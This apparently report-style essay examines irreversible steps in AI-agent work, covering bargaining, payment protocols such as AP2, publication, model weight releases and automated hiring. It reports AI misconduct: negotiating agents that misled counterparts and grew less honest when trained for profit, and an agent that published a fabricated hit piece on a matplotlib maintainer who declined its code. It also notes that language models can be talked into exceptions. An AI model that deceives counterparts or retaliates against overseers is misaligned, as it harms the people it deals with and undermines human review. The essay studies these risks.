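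Revealing a limit may therefore cost less against these models than the bicycle example suggests. Relying on this would be risky, though. The informed agents regularly made misleading statements but failed to profit from them, and when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents to make more money, the agents became better at bargaining and less honest.

An agent may also lose money by revealing that it is an agent. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) reports an experiment that labelled some players as human and others as AI. In agreements between two players, those labelled human earned an estimated 7 pence more. An honest agent can't avoid this loss by hiding what it is, and it can't take the disclosure back if the other side then bargains harder.

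### The cost of asking first

Requiring a person to approve each offer can also make the results worse. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. The chips were worth different amounts to different players, and every offer or refusal revealed something about those values. Each person played one game with an AI adviser whose suggestions they could change, one with an AI coach that commented on their own plans, and one with an AI delegate whose actions they could not veto. They could also choose to play without the AI.

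In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved 54 per cent of the greatest possible gain. Access to the delegate raised this by about 8 percentage points, and access to the adviser by less than 1. The evidence for the delegate's advantage is weak, because the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for testing three kinds of help. Still, the delegate, adviser and coach all used the same model, and people with the adviser or coach often changed or ignored good suggestions. The model also took more than 10 seconds to respond in 60-second turns, which left people less time to think about its advice.

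When asked which they would use again, 44 per cent of participants chose the adviser and 19 per cent chose the delegate. Among other designs, the researchers propose a delegate whose user has a short time to veto each action. This holding period would let most offers go ahead without explicit approval.

### Getting the money back

A mistaken contract does less harm if the payer can recover the money. This depends mostly on the payment method.

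| Payment | How the payer may get the money back | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Card | The bank that issued the card can take the money back from the merchant, which is called a chargeback | The payer needs a valid reason, such as fraud or goods that never arrived, and has to act within a deadline |
| Bank transfer | The payer's bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money | The recipient usually has to agree, and may already have moved the money |
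| Cryptocurrency | The recipient can send it back | No bank or card company can force them to, although an exchange can alter balances in accounts it controls |

A chargeback doesn't return goods that the merchant has already sent, and the merchant can contest it. Some countries also protect people who make bank transfers. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending a domestic transfer, up to £85,000, even if the fraudster keeps the money. These rules assume that the fraudster deceived a person, so they may not cover a payment that an agent was tricked into making.

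Bitcoin has no central operator that can cancel a payment. The network adds a new block of transactions about every ten minutes, and each block makes the earlier ones harder to reverse. Quoine could undo its trades only because the bitcoin was still in accounts on its own books. If B2C2 had withdrawn the coins to a private wallet, Quoine would have needed B2C2's cooperation or a court order to get them back.

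Sellers have good reason to want payments that can't be reversed, because they can then hand over the goods at once, even to a stranger. When a customer pays by card, the seller bears some of the risk of a dispute and has to cover it in its prices. For an agent's owner, a card is usually safer when the agent buys from unfamiliar sellers, because the owner may not discover a fraud until days later.

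### Recording what the user agreed to

A payment dispute is harder to settle when an agent made the purchase. The customer may say they never wanted the item, and the merchant can't tell whether the agent followed its instructions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules that addresses this problem. More than 60 companies, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

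AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* gives a user two ways to authorise a purchase. If the user is present, they review the finished basket and sign it digitally. If they will be absent, they sign limits in advance, such as a budget and the payment methods the agent may use, and the agent later fills a basket and signs it with its own digital key. Any change to a signed record can be detected.

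The merchant then checks that the basket meets the user's conditions, and the company that supplies the payment details checks the budget. Both must use ordinary code that follows fixed rules, because someone might talk a language model into making an exception. For the same reason, no language model may control the screen on which the user gives consent.

An agent could get around a $100 limit by using the same permission for ten $100 purchases. AP2 therefore forbids agents from reusing a permission unless the first attempt was rejected, and recommends that permissions expire as soon as the task allows. If a user signs 20 separate $100 permissions, the agent can spend up to $2,000.

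The order of the steps also protects the buyer's bargaining position. The merchant commits to a basket and price before it receives the agent's authorisation, and the budget goes to the payment companies instead of the merchant. If the merchant could see a budget of 100 dollars first, it might charge 100 for something it would have sold for 80. The protection is weaker if the merchant processes its own payments, which AP2 allows.

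After the purchase, the merchant and the payment companies issue signed receipts. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, lets banks, card networks and merchants each check what the user approved without trusting another company's logs. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for its sign-in standards, writes that Google and Mastercard have contributed both schemes to the alliance to standardise.

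These records make it easier to tell whether an agent exceeded its authority, but AP2 doesn't specify how banks and merchants should resolve a dispute. The records could count against a customer whose agent obeyed its limits but bought the wrong thing. If someone had signed a permission to buy a snowboard for up to 100 dollars and the agent bought an unwanted second one, the record would show that they had authorised the purchase. To prevent that error, the customer would need to approve the finished basket or have time to cancel before the seller ships it.

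## Publication

Taking down a published work doesn't reverse the effects of publishing it. Readers learn what the work says, keep copies and cite it. The parties to a contract can agree to cancel it, but an author usually doesn't know who all the readers are and so can't ask for their agreement. Publication also puts a public date on a claim, which can settle who was first, and it can damage the reputation of anyone the work describes.

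### What remains after a withdrawal

Many scientists post papers on the website arXiv before other researchers have reviewed them. They can delete a paper during the short period between submitting it and arXiv announcing it. After that, they can only add a new version that is marked as withdrawn and gives a reason. The new version has no link to the text, but anyone can still download the earlier ones in full, according to arXiv's help page *Withdrawing an article*. The biology server bioRxiv also keeps papers except in extraordinary circumstances, according to its *Preprint withdrawals* (2023).

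arXiv deliberately makes papers permanent. Somebody from arXiv argued on an open-access mailing list that authors who want a paper to prove they were first must accept that it has become part of the scholarly record. arXiv had removed papers in very few cases, for copyright infringement or personal insult. By September 2024, authors had withdrawn more than 14,000 papers from the site. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) sorted the reasons into ten categories, including critical errors and breaches of policy.

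Marking a paper as withdrawn doesn't stop people from relying on it. In *Continued use of retracted papers* (2021), Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider studied 7,813 retracted papers in the biomedical index PubMed. They found 13,252 passages that cited one of these papers after its retraction, and only 722 of them (5.4 per cent) mentioned the retraction. Some of the citing authors had probably finished writing before the retraction appeared. But authors described the papers in much the same way before and after they were retracted, which suggests that many never learned of the retraction. Citations eventually dwindled as the papers aged.

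### The A-Lab paper and its correction

In November 2023 the team behind A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* in *Nature*. The abstract, as reproduced by the medical literature service QxMD, reports 41 "novel compounds" from 58 targets in 17 days. Computer calculations had predicted that the targets would be stable. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified each product from its X-ray diffraction pattern, which depends on how the atoms are arranged.

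A group including the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave examined each product and concluded in 2024 that none was a new material. They objected that the automatic analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable, and they thought that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. In the predicted structures, each element had its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals different elements often share positions at random, and many of these disordered versions were already in the literature.

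In the correction, published about two years after the paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say they meant "novel" to describe materials new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake and reanalysed the other 40 by hand. They confirmed the software's conclusion for 36 and found the other four inconclusive. Reviewers checked this second analysis.

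The number of successes therefore fell only from 41 to 36, but the change in the meaning of "novel" matters much more. It would be remarkable for a laboratory to discover 41 materials in 17 days. Making 36 materials that were new to its software is still useful, but mainly as evidence that robots can do this type of chemistry.

*Nature* could change its own pages but not other sites. The supplement to the paper now has "inorganic materials" in its title instead of "novel materials", but in June 2026 a University of Minnesota page still showed the old title. The correction also couldn't reach everyone who had read the original claim during those two years and formed a view of how well autonomous laboratories work.

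The team had the X-ray patterns before it published and could have analysed them by hand first, which would probably have delayed the paper by weeks. But *Nature*'s reviewers had also accepted the claims, so a delay would have helped only if someone with the right expertise had used it to look for these errors.

### Checked proofs and disputed credit

Mathematicians can now rule out most errors before they publish. They can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Scientific American, this all but guarantees that the proof is correct. People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant to prove. This usually takes far less work than checking the proof, and neither check uses anything up.

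On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a Lean-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a fluid starting at rest can reach infinite speed in a finite time, even if the outside force on it is smooth.

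Quanta Magazine reports that the announcement came 12 hours after one from Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher working with Buckmaster in a private capacity. They had proved a similar result for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, a fluid's internal friction. Their proof also used a smooth outside force.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had checked their Euler proof in Lean on 22 August and wanted to spend weeks making it readable. Waiting made sense as long as nobody else was close. Then rumours spread that AI had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI says it heard the rumours on 1 September and set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems. A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. Buckmaster and Alpöge released their papers sooner than they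 had planned, and Buckmaster apologised for how badly some of the papers read.

Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI got the idea for its approach from the pair's work, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Few other people were trying to break the equations with a smooth force. The pair had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project, and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those drafts.

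OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It had given different groups of agents every version of the problem, with and without an outside force. In its announcement, OpenAI said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it couldn't rule it out. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a firmer denial, which says that Buckmaster's prompts over the previous two months could not have influenced the system at all.

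They also disagree about a call on 6 September. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI twice asked to have Alpöge removed from authorship and, when Buckmaster threatened to go public, replied, "Why would you ruin your career?" In TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck denies ever trying to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work, and says the discussion was about who might rewrite OpenAI's proof, which seemed an inappropriate job for an Anthropic employee. Bubeck apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career. No independent body has tested either account.

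OpenAI's agents also solved the Euler problem, but without an outside force. This counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour, because a team that had copied the pair's approach would more likely have used a force there too. It doesn't show what the team had heard when it decided where to focus. TNW lists evidence that could help, including the agents' logs and whether the pair's Codex data was eligible for training.

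Nobody could tell, even from full logs, what would have happened without the rumour. Rivals who hear that somebody has solved a problem learn that it can be solved, which helps them even before they see any of the proof. OpenAI has recognised the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem and says it doesn't intend to claim the prize. These are compensating actions, and they don't settle how much credit each side deserves for Navier–Stokes.

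Authors who need time to polish a proof can publish its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. The code reveals nothing about the proof but lets them show later that they had that exact file when they published the code. Galileo did something similar in 1610 when he announced discoveries as anagrams. A fingerprint would have helped Buckmaster and Alpöge prove when they had their result, though publishing one might well have started a rumour.

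### STOC makes submissions public

The organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, worry about correct proofs that their authors don't understand. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without knowing the field. The organisers expect more submissions, more mediocre papers, and speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own work.

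Each author may submit at most five papers under their own name to STOC 2027. An author must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk, and allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The videos stay private, but the organisers post every submitted paper publicly.

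Posting the papers makes submission irreversible, which is why it works as a commitment, as with Schelling's house buyer. Previously, people outside the review process might never see a rejected draft, so a careless submission did its authors little harm. Now their names stay attached to it, which the organisers want to encourage people to send complete papers instead of drafts rushed to meet the deadline.

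The threat is weaker for people with no reputation in the field to lose. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, has a rule that suits this case better. It lets most authors submit up to 20 papers, but anyone who has never published at a major conference in the area can submit only one.

STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years. The total is slightly above the 1,200 to 1,600 that the organisers had thought reasonable to expect. The rules didn't prevent a large increase, but there might have been many more papers without them.

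### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the code. Shambaugh declined it because the project requires that a person understand each contribution and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then researched his past work and published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post presented invented details as fact.

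Declining the code was easy to reverse, since a maintainer can reopen a proposal at any time. It also mattered little, because the maintainers later decided the improvement wasn't worth having. Publishing the blog post was the irreversible step. A day later the agent published an apology saying it had "crossed a line", but the attack stayed online, according to heise online's *WTF*.

By then many people had read the agent's blog post. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. This suggests, though less reliably than a survey would, that the first account people read had a strong effect on them. Shambaugh was unusually well placed to respond, because he knew how such agents worked and had several hours that day to write a reply.

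The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that AI had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. It took the article down and admitted the error, but an archived copy survives. The site wrote in its retraction that the story had not met its standards, and some readers mistakenly took this to mean that the attack itself was in doubt. Shambaugh asked Ars Technica to restore the full text and state exactly what was wrong with it.

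He also asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so that there would be a public record. Deleting a false accusation can make it harder for its target to answer, because people who remember the accusation can no longer check it. A visible correction attached to the original may therefore help the target more than removal.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to blog often, and usually answered its questions about comments with instructions such as "you respond, dont ask me". By this account, nobody reviewed the attack before it was published. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

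A holding period would have done no harm here, because nobody needed to read about a rejected code change that day. But the operator, who kept the agent running for six days after the attack, might well not have read the draft.

### Releasing model weights

A language model's weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw a faulty version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when an update made ChatGPT flatter users excessively. If a company publishes the weights, it can release a better version but can't make anyone stop using the old one.

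Even a limited release can become a public one. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Meta could ask for links to be removed, but it couldn't delete files already on people's computers. A developer therefore can't test the effects of a release by giving the weights to one per cent of users, because any of them can pass the weights to the rest.

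Releasing an open model is also intrinsically irreversible work, at least for users who want a model that no company can change or withdraw. A hospital that has built a system around the model can keep using it, and so can a criminal who has removed its safeguards. Shambaugh points out that no central organisation could shut down agents like the one that attacked him, which run on a mix of commercial and open models, using software already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

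The developer can do most of its testing before it releases the weights. While the model runs only on its own servers, the developer can watch how people misuse it, pay experts to try to retrain it for harmful purposes, and withdraw it if necessary. This testing can't reveal everything, because outsiders will have unlimited time to look for ways to modify the weights and may find some that the experts missed.

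### What a delay would lose

Papers, proofs and weights all fit the pattern of a single final step, but other publications leave less time for preparation.

| Publication | What can be ready beforehand | Loss from waiting another day |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper or proof | Everything | Usually little, unless a rival is close |
| Model weights | Everything, including tests of a hosted version | Usually little, apart from lost ground to competitors |
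| Scheduled company results | Figures and text | High once the announced time arrives |
| Unexpected company news | Procedures and contacts | High, since investors are trading without it |
| Earthquake report | A template and automatic checks | Most of the value |

The law sometimes limits how long an organization can delay publication. The European Union generally requires companies listed on its stock markets to publish price-sensitive information as soon as possible, though it lets them wait in some circumstances.

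Even fast publication leaves time for checks that take a fraction of a second. In June 2017 the *Los Angeles Times*'s automatic reporter, Quakebot, announced a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Santa Barbara that had actually happened in 1925. Scientists had been correcting the earthquake's recorded location, and a software fault sent out an alert dated 2025. A rule that rejected future dates would have stopped the story without slowing down reports of real earthquakes.

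Live reporters can also work in steps, first publishing only what they have confirmed and adding details later. This makes each possible error smaller, but even an error that is quickly corrected can have lasting effects if people act on it at once. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. American share prices fell by about 1 per cent and recovered within minutes, but people who had sold at the lowest prices didn't get their shares back.

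## Hiring

Most hiring decisions are private, so a wrong one may never be discovered the way an error in a published paper can be. Hiring also involves two irreversible steps. The employer commits itself when a candidate accepts its offer, and the candidates it rejects lose their chance at that job.

### Offers and rejections

An offer usually comes at the end of a long process. Employers can read applications, hold interviews and set tests before making an offer, so for them hiring fits the pattern of a single final step. A candidate who accepts may then resign from another job.

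If a hire turns out badly, the employer can compensate by dismissing the person. Dismissal stops future wages, but it doesn't recover the money already spent on wages and training, or give the worker back the job they left to take this one. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone at any time for almost any lawful reason. In Germany, the main legal protection against dismissal, which doesn't cover very small firms, begins after six months, so a six-month probation period gives the employer time to discover a mistake.

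Suppose one hire in ten is bad, and each bad hire costs 6,000 dollars in wages and training before the employer notices. A perfect check before the offer would be worth up to 600 dollars per hire if dismissal is free, and up to 2,100 dollars if dismissal costs another 15,000.

A rejection harms the employer much less. Often nobody makes a decision, because the applicant falls below a cut-off in the software, misses a test or never hears back. The employer is worse off only if the applicant would have done better than the person it hired, and it rarely finds out because it never sees rejected applicants do the job. Applicants seldom learn why they were rejected and usually have no way to appeal.

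A rejection is intrinsically irreversible once the employer has filled its only vacancy, because reversing it would mean taking the job from somebody else. After a first-stage rejection, the employer still has the application and can reconsider the candidate until somebody takes the job, so the rejection becomes final only because nobody looks at the application again.

### How rejections add up

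*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers, which the software company pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each type of job, a model compared each applicant's results with those of at least 50 current employees and either recommended the applicant or didn't.

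On average, the software did not recommend 41.8 per cent of applications. A hiring manager was unlikely to consider these further, since the average position attracted 2,404 applications.

An applicant's rejections were not independent. The company stored the results of the games and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could count against later applications. If each application had a separate 41.8 per cent chance of failing, about 3 per cent of people who applied to four positions would fail at all four, but 10 per cent did. Among those who applied to ten, about 1 in 6,000 would fail at all ten, but 4 per cent did. This comparison ignores differences between positions, but Bommasani and colleagues allowed for those and still found more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

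Shared software may not explain the whole gap, because any good system would repeatedly reject a person who lacks what most of these jobs require. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and the rejections looked independent of one another. But the researchers had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in ability that would make rejections cluster.

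A rejected applicant can compensate mainly by applying elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics rerun the stored results of 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each person. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied to only some of the jobs, an applicant needed 25 applications to have a 99.9 per cent chance of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the models had judged independently. A recommendation only gets the application in front of a recruiter.

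*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that an applicant rejected by one firm can still be hired by another that uses the same ranking. If each firm hires the best person still available, the applicant can get a job once the people ranked above them have found work. A shared ranking then changes who is left without a job, but not how many people are. The argument is weaker when firms use a fixed cut-off, because an applicant who scores below it is rejected no matter how many rivals have found work. Still, it suggests that the main harm is that the same people keep being rejected, not that there are fewer jobs.

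Repeated small harms can also fall on one group. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants. American regulators may suspect discrimination when the ratio of these rates is below 0.8, and here it was 0.90. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found that the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 in about 11 per cent of positions, and that those positions received 26 per cent of Black applicants' applications. A recruiter who reviews one application at a time can't see such a pattern.

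### The AI interview experiment

Screening software rejects people on limited information. An AI interviewer could collect more, because it can talk to far more applicants than a recruiter has time for. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested one with a company that recruits customer service workers in the Philippines. Of 70,884 applications, 67,056 were eligible. The company randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an AI interviewer and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let the remaining 13,396 applicants choose.

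The AI voice agent identified itself as an AI and used the same interview guide as the recruiters. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applicants who | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
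| Were still employed after one month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

The AI interviews led to 12 per cent more offers, 18 per cent more job starts and 17 per cent more people still employed after a month. They covered a median of nine topics, compared with five in the human interviews, which may have helped recruiters recognise suitable applicants.

A month after starting work, 82 per cent of the people who had an AI interview were still there (2,172 of 2,653), the same share as among the others who started (626 of 763). Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports 6 per cent better retention among people who started the job, but in the paper that figure is for people who accepted an offer, some of whom never started. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the productivity of the people hired did not decline.

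Nobody can observe how a rejected applicant would have performed, but this comparison is unusually good evidence about wrongful rejections. The two groups were alike at the start, and the AI interviews led to about eight more lasting hires per 1,000 applicants than the usual process, which was probably losing some people who could do the job.

The employers could also reverse their offers fairly easily. About 41 per cent of the workers who left after starting did so because the employer ended the job, mainly for absence or failed performance checks.

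A person approved every offer, but before the interviews, software rejected applicants whose online applications scored below a threshold for detail. About 7 per cent of AI interviews ended in a technical failure, and another 5 per cent ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI. Applicants who did not complete the test couldn't reach the stage where a recruiter decided, so unless somebody follows up, a software crash can end an application without anyone judging it.

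Later experiments support parts of this result but don't replicate it. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied applicants for junior technical jobs. Some recruiters saw a report from an AI interview as well as the résumé. Of the candidates they shortlisted, 46 per cent passed a final interview, compared with 29 per cent of those shortlisted without the report. The managers who held the final interviews didn't know which group the candidates were in. A second experiment found a 20-point difference, but the standard error was 11.8 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Two of the researchers were affiliated with the company that makes the AI interviewer.

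In both experiments, about 75 per cent of the people invited did not complete the AI interview, which took 30 to 40 minutes. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, studied recorded interviews that an AI assesses. According to Aka and colleagues, requiring such an interview reduced the share of applicants who continued by about 53 per cent, with the strongest effect on women and the best-qualified applicants. An AI interview can therefore help an employer judge the applicants who take it, but it can also drive others away before anyone assesses them.

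### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software to employers, in 2023, alleging that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time, according to *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias* (Lada, Neal and colleagues, 2025). One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which the judge took as a sign that no person had made the decision.

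American law mainly holds employers responsible for discrimination in hiring, so Mobley had to explain why a software vendor should be liable. The court rejected his first argument, that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it recruited candidates. It accepted that Workday could be a legal "agent", someone who acts on another's behalf. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates. If the theory succeeds at trial, an applicant could sue one vendor instead of many employers.

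In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a collective, which each person has to opt into, and more than 15,000 have done so. The standard for provisional approval is low, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Workday had warned that notices might have to go to "hundreds of millions" of people, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025).

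In January 2026, Workday argued that the federal age law doesn't protect job applicants from practices that unintentionally disadvantage older people, HR Dive reports. The age claim has continued. The judge has also allowed claims under California law and a disability claim based on indirect signs such as gaps in employment, according to the employers' association ASE.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective and to refuse a wider class action that could cover millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the decisions and that, for most people in the collective, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly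 500 that had not.

The last comparison is weak evidence about the software, because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected wherever they applied. A useful comparison would include successful applicants. The lack of evidence about who received a score is still an obstacle for the plaintiffs, because applicants can't see how an employer has configured its software. The court has not decided whether the software discriminates. It will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, four years after Mobley sued, by which time other people will long since have filled most of the jobs he wanted.

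### The law on automated hiring decisions

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble lists online recruitment without human involvement as an example. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, if the decision is needed to enter into a contract, or if another law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

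Having a person merely click "approve" may not be enough to avoid this rule. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit agency made an automated decision when it automatically produced a score that lenders relied on heavily, even though the lenders had the final say. The case was not about hiring, but the same reasoning could cover a score that recruiters almost always follow.

The EU's AI Act also classes software that filters or evaluates job applicants as high-risk. The main duties for such systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them by 16 months (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The legal scholar Raposo argues that the changes mostly provided more time (2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). The United States has no comparable federal law, but some states and cities have their own rules.

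| Rule | What it means for hiring | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits decisions made without a person | May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, disclosure duty | An AI interviewer has to be identifiable as an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Risk management, data governance and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audits and notice to applicants | July 2023 |
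| Illinois, amended Human Rights Act | Notice to applicants; no AI use with discriminatory effects | 1 January 2026 |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Employers can't use AI as a defence against discrimination claims | 1 October 2026 |

Article 22 can lead to a fresh decision for someone who has already been turned down, whereas a bias audit mainly helps future applicants. New York City can fine employers up to $1,500 a day per violation, but a state audit in December 2025 found fault with the city's enforcement (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, which also covers Connecticut's law). Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's guidance lets auditors pool data from several employers, which can hide discrimination in individual positions.

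### What approving offers leaves unchecked

Employers often use software to screen applications but leave offers to a person. For the average pymetrics position, the software would set aside about 1,005 of the 2,404 applications. If 100 of those applicants were suitable, the manager who approves the final offer would never see them. The manager might notice if the chosen candidate is unsuitable, but the employer could also correct that mistake later by dismissing the person.

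Human approval of offers therefore doesn't make automated screening reversible. Rejections can be reversed only if somebody reviews them while the vacancy is still open. A recruiter who spends five minutes on each of the 1,005 applications would need about 84 hours, but a random sample of 50 would take just over four. If the software had wrongly rejected one applicant in ten, the sample would contain five such people on average, and the chance of it containing none would be less than 1 per cent. The recruiter should judge the sample without seeing the software's scores, to avoid copying its mistakes.

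Checking a sample of rejected applications reveals a common fault in the screening software, but to find everyone the fault affected, the employer has to correct the software and rerun it on the stored applications. Rerunning it takes little time, so in this respect automated screening is easier to reverse than human screening. A recruiter can't reread a thousand applications in a few seconds with one bias removed.

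Recruiters can also look beyond the software's choices. At Jobindex, a Danish job portal and recruitment agency, they can add candidates from their own searches after seeing the AI's suggestions, according to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026). This may recover some good candidates the software missed, but only those a recruiter thinks to search for.

Little evidence supports removing people from the hiring process altogether. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, examined 40 works on recruitment systems, and none established that an AI could safely make the final decision. They did not intend their selection to represent the whole field.

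All of these checks depend on the job still being open. An employer that delays its rejection emails by a week but fills the job on the second day gains nothing from the delay. Once somebody has started work, the employer can correct its software for the next search and invite the people it wrongly rejected to apply again, but it can't give them the job they applied for.

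## What the six kinds of work share and where they differ

In much irreversible work, mistakes harm people who don't decide how carefully to check each step, such as a job applicant whom an employer's software wrongly rejects.

| Work | Why nobody can undo it | Harm from one bad step | Pattern | Compensation | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiments | They use up material | A few cents for an ordinary well, or the whole inquiry for an irreplaceable sample | Repeated steps | Another run, if material remains | The laboratory, or whoever supplied the sample |
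| Driving and surgery | Collisions and cuts damage bodies | Injury or death | Repeated steps in driving; a few cuts in surgery, each after movements that allow a retry | Treatment and damages | Patients, passengers and other road users |
| Messages to outsiders | The recipient learns something and may act on it | Usually a few minutes, sometimes hundreds of dollars | Repeated steps in a conversation; a single final step for a formal notice | Correction, apology or payment | The recipient, unless the sender pays |
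| Negotiations, contracts and payments | The other side learns the agent's limit, and a contract binds both | Part or all of the value of the deal | Repeated offers, then a single acceptance | Refund, or cancellation if both agree | Usually the agent's owner |
| Publication | Readers learn from the work and copy it | From mild embarrassment to lasting misuse of released model weights | Single final step | Correction or notice of withdrawal | Readers and the people described, as well as the author |
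| Hiring | Somebody else gets the job | Wages and training for a bad hire, or a lost job for a wrongly rejected applicant | Single final step for an offer; many rejections before it | Dismissal, or an invitation to apply again | The employer for a bad hire, the applicant for a wrong rejection |

A laboratory has good reason to be careful with its own reagents because it bears the loss if they are wasted. When the loss falls on outsiders, an operator's care depends more on courts, regulators and its reputation. Compensation is also easier when the operator knows who lost what. For example, an airline can work out how much its chatbot cost a customer, but an author seldom knows who relied on a mistaken paper.

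The harm varies as much within each kind of work as between kinds. The same robot movement can waste 3 cents' worth of mixture or a patient's only biopsy, so the amount of checking should depend on the step.

### Approving one step or many

When work ends in a single irreversible step, a person can approve that step without slowing the preparation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) timed people as they decided whether to let an agent act. Those who saw a full log of the agent's work took a median of 39 seconds. If an agent has spent an hour preparing a contract, a 39-second review adds about 1 per cent to the total time.

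When an agent's work involves repeated irreversible steps, it has to wait for each approval before it can learn what to do next. If it takes 300 such steps, one every ten seconds, the same 39 seconds per step adds more than three hours to 50 minutes of work, even if the reviewer never leaves the screen.

A person can instead approve many steps at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that request approval for each tool call, a group of related actions, or a whole plan. The coding agent Devin asks a person to approve its plan and later the finished code change. But in a chain of experiments, each step depends on the last result, so the person has to approve limits instead, such as a maximum number of tests or a total budget.

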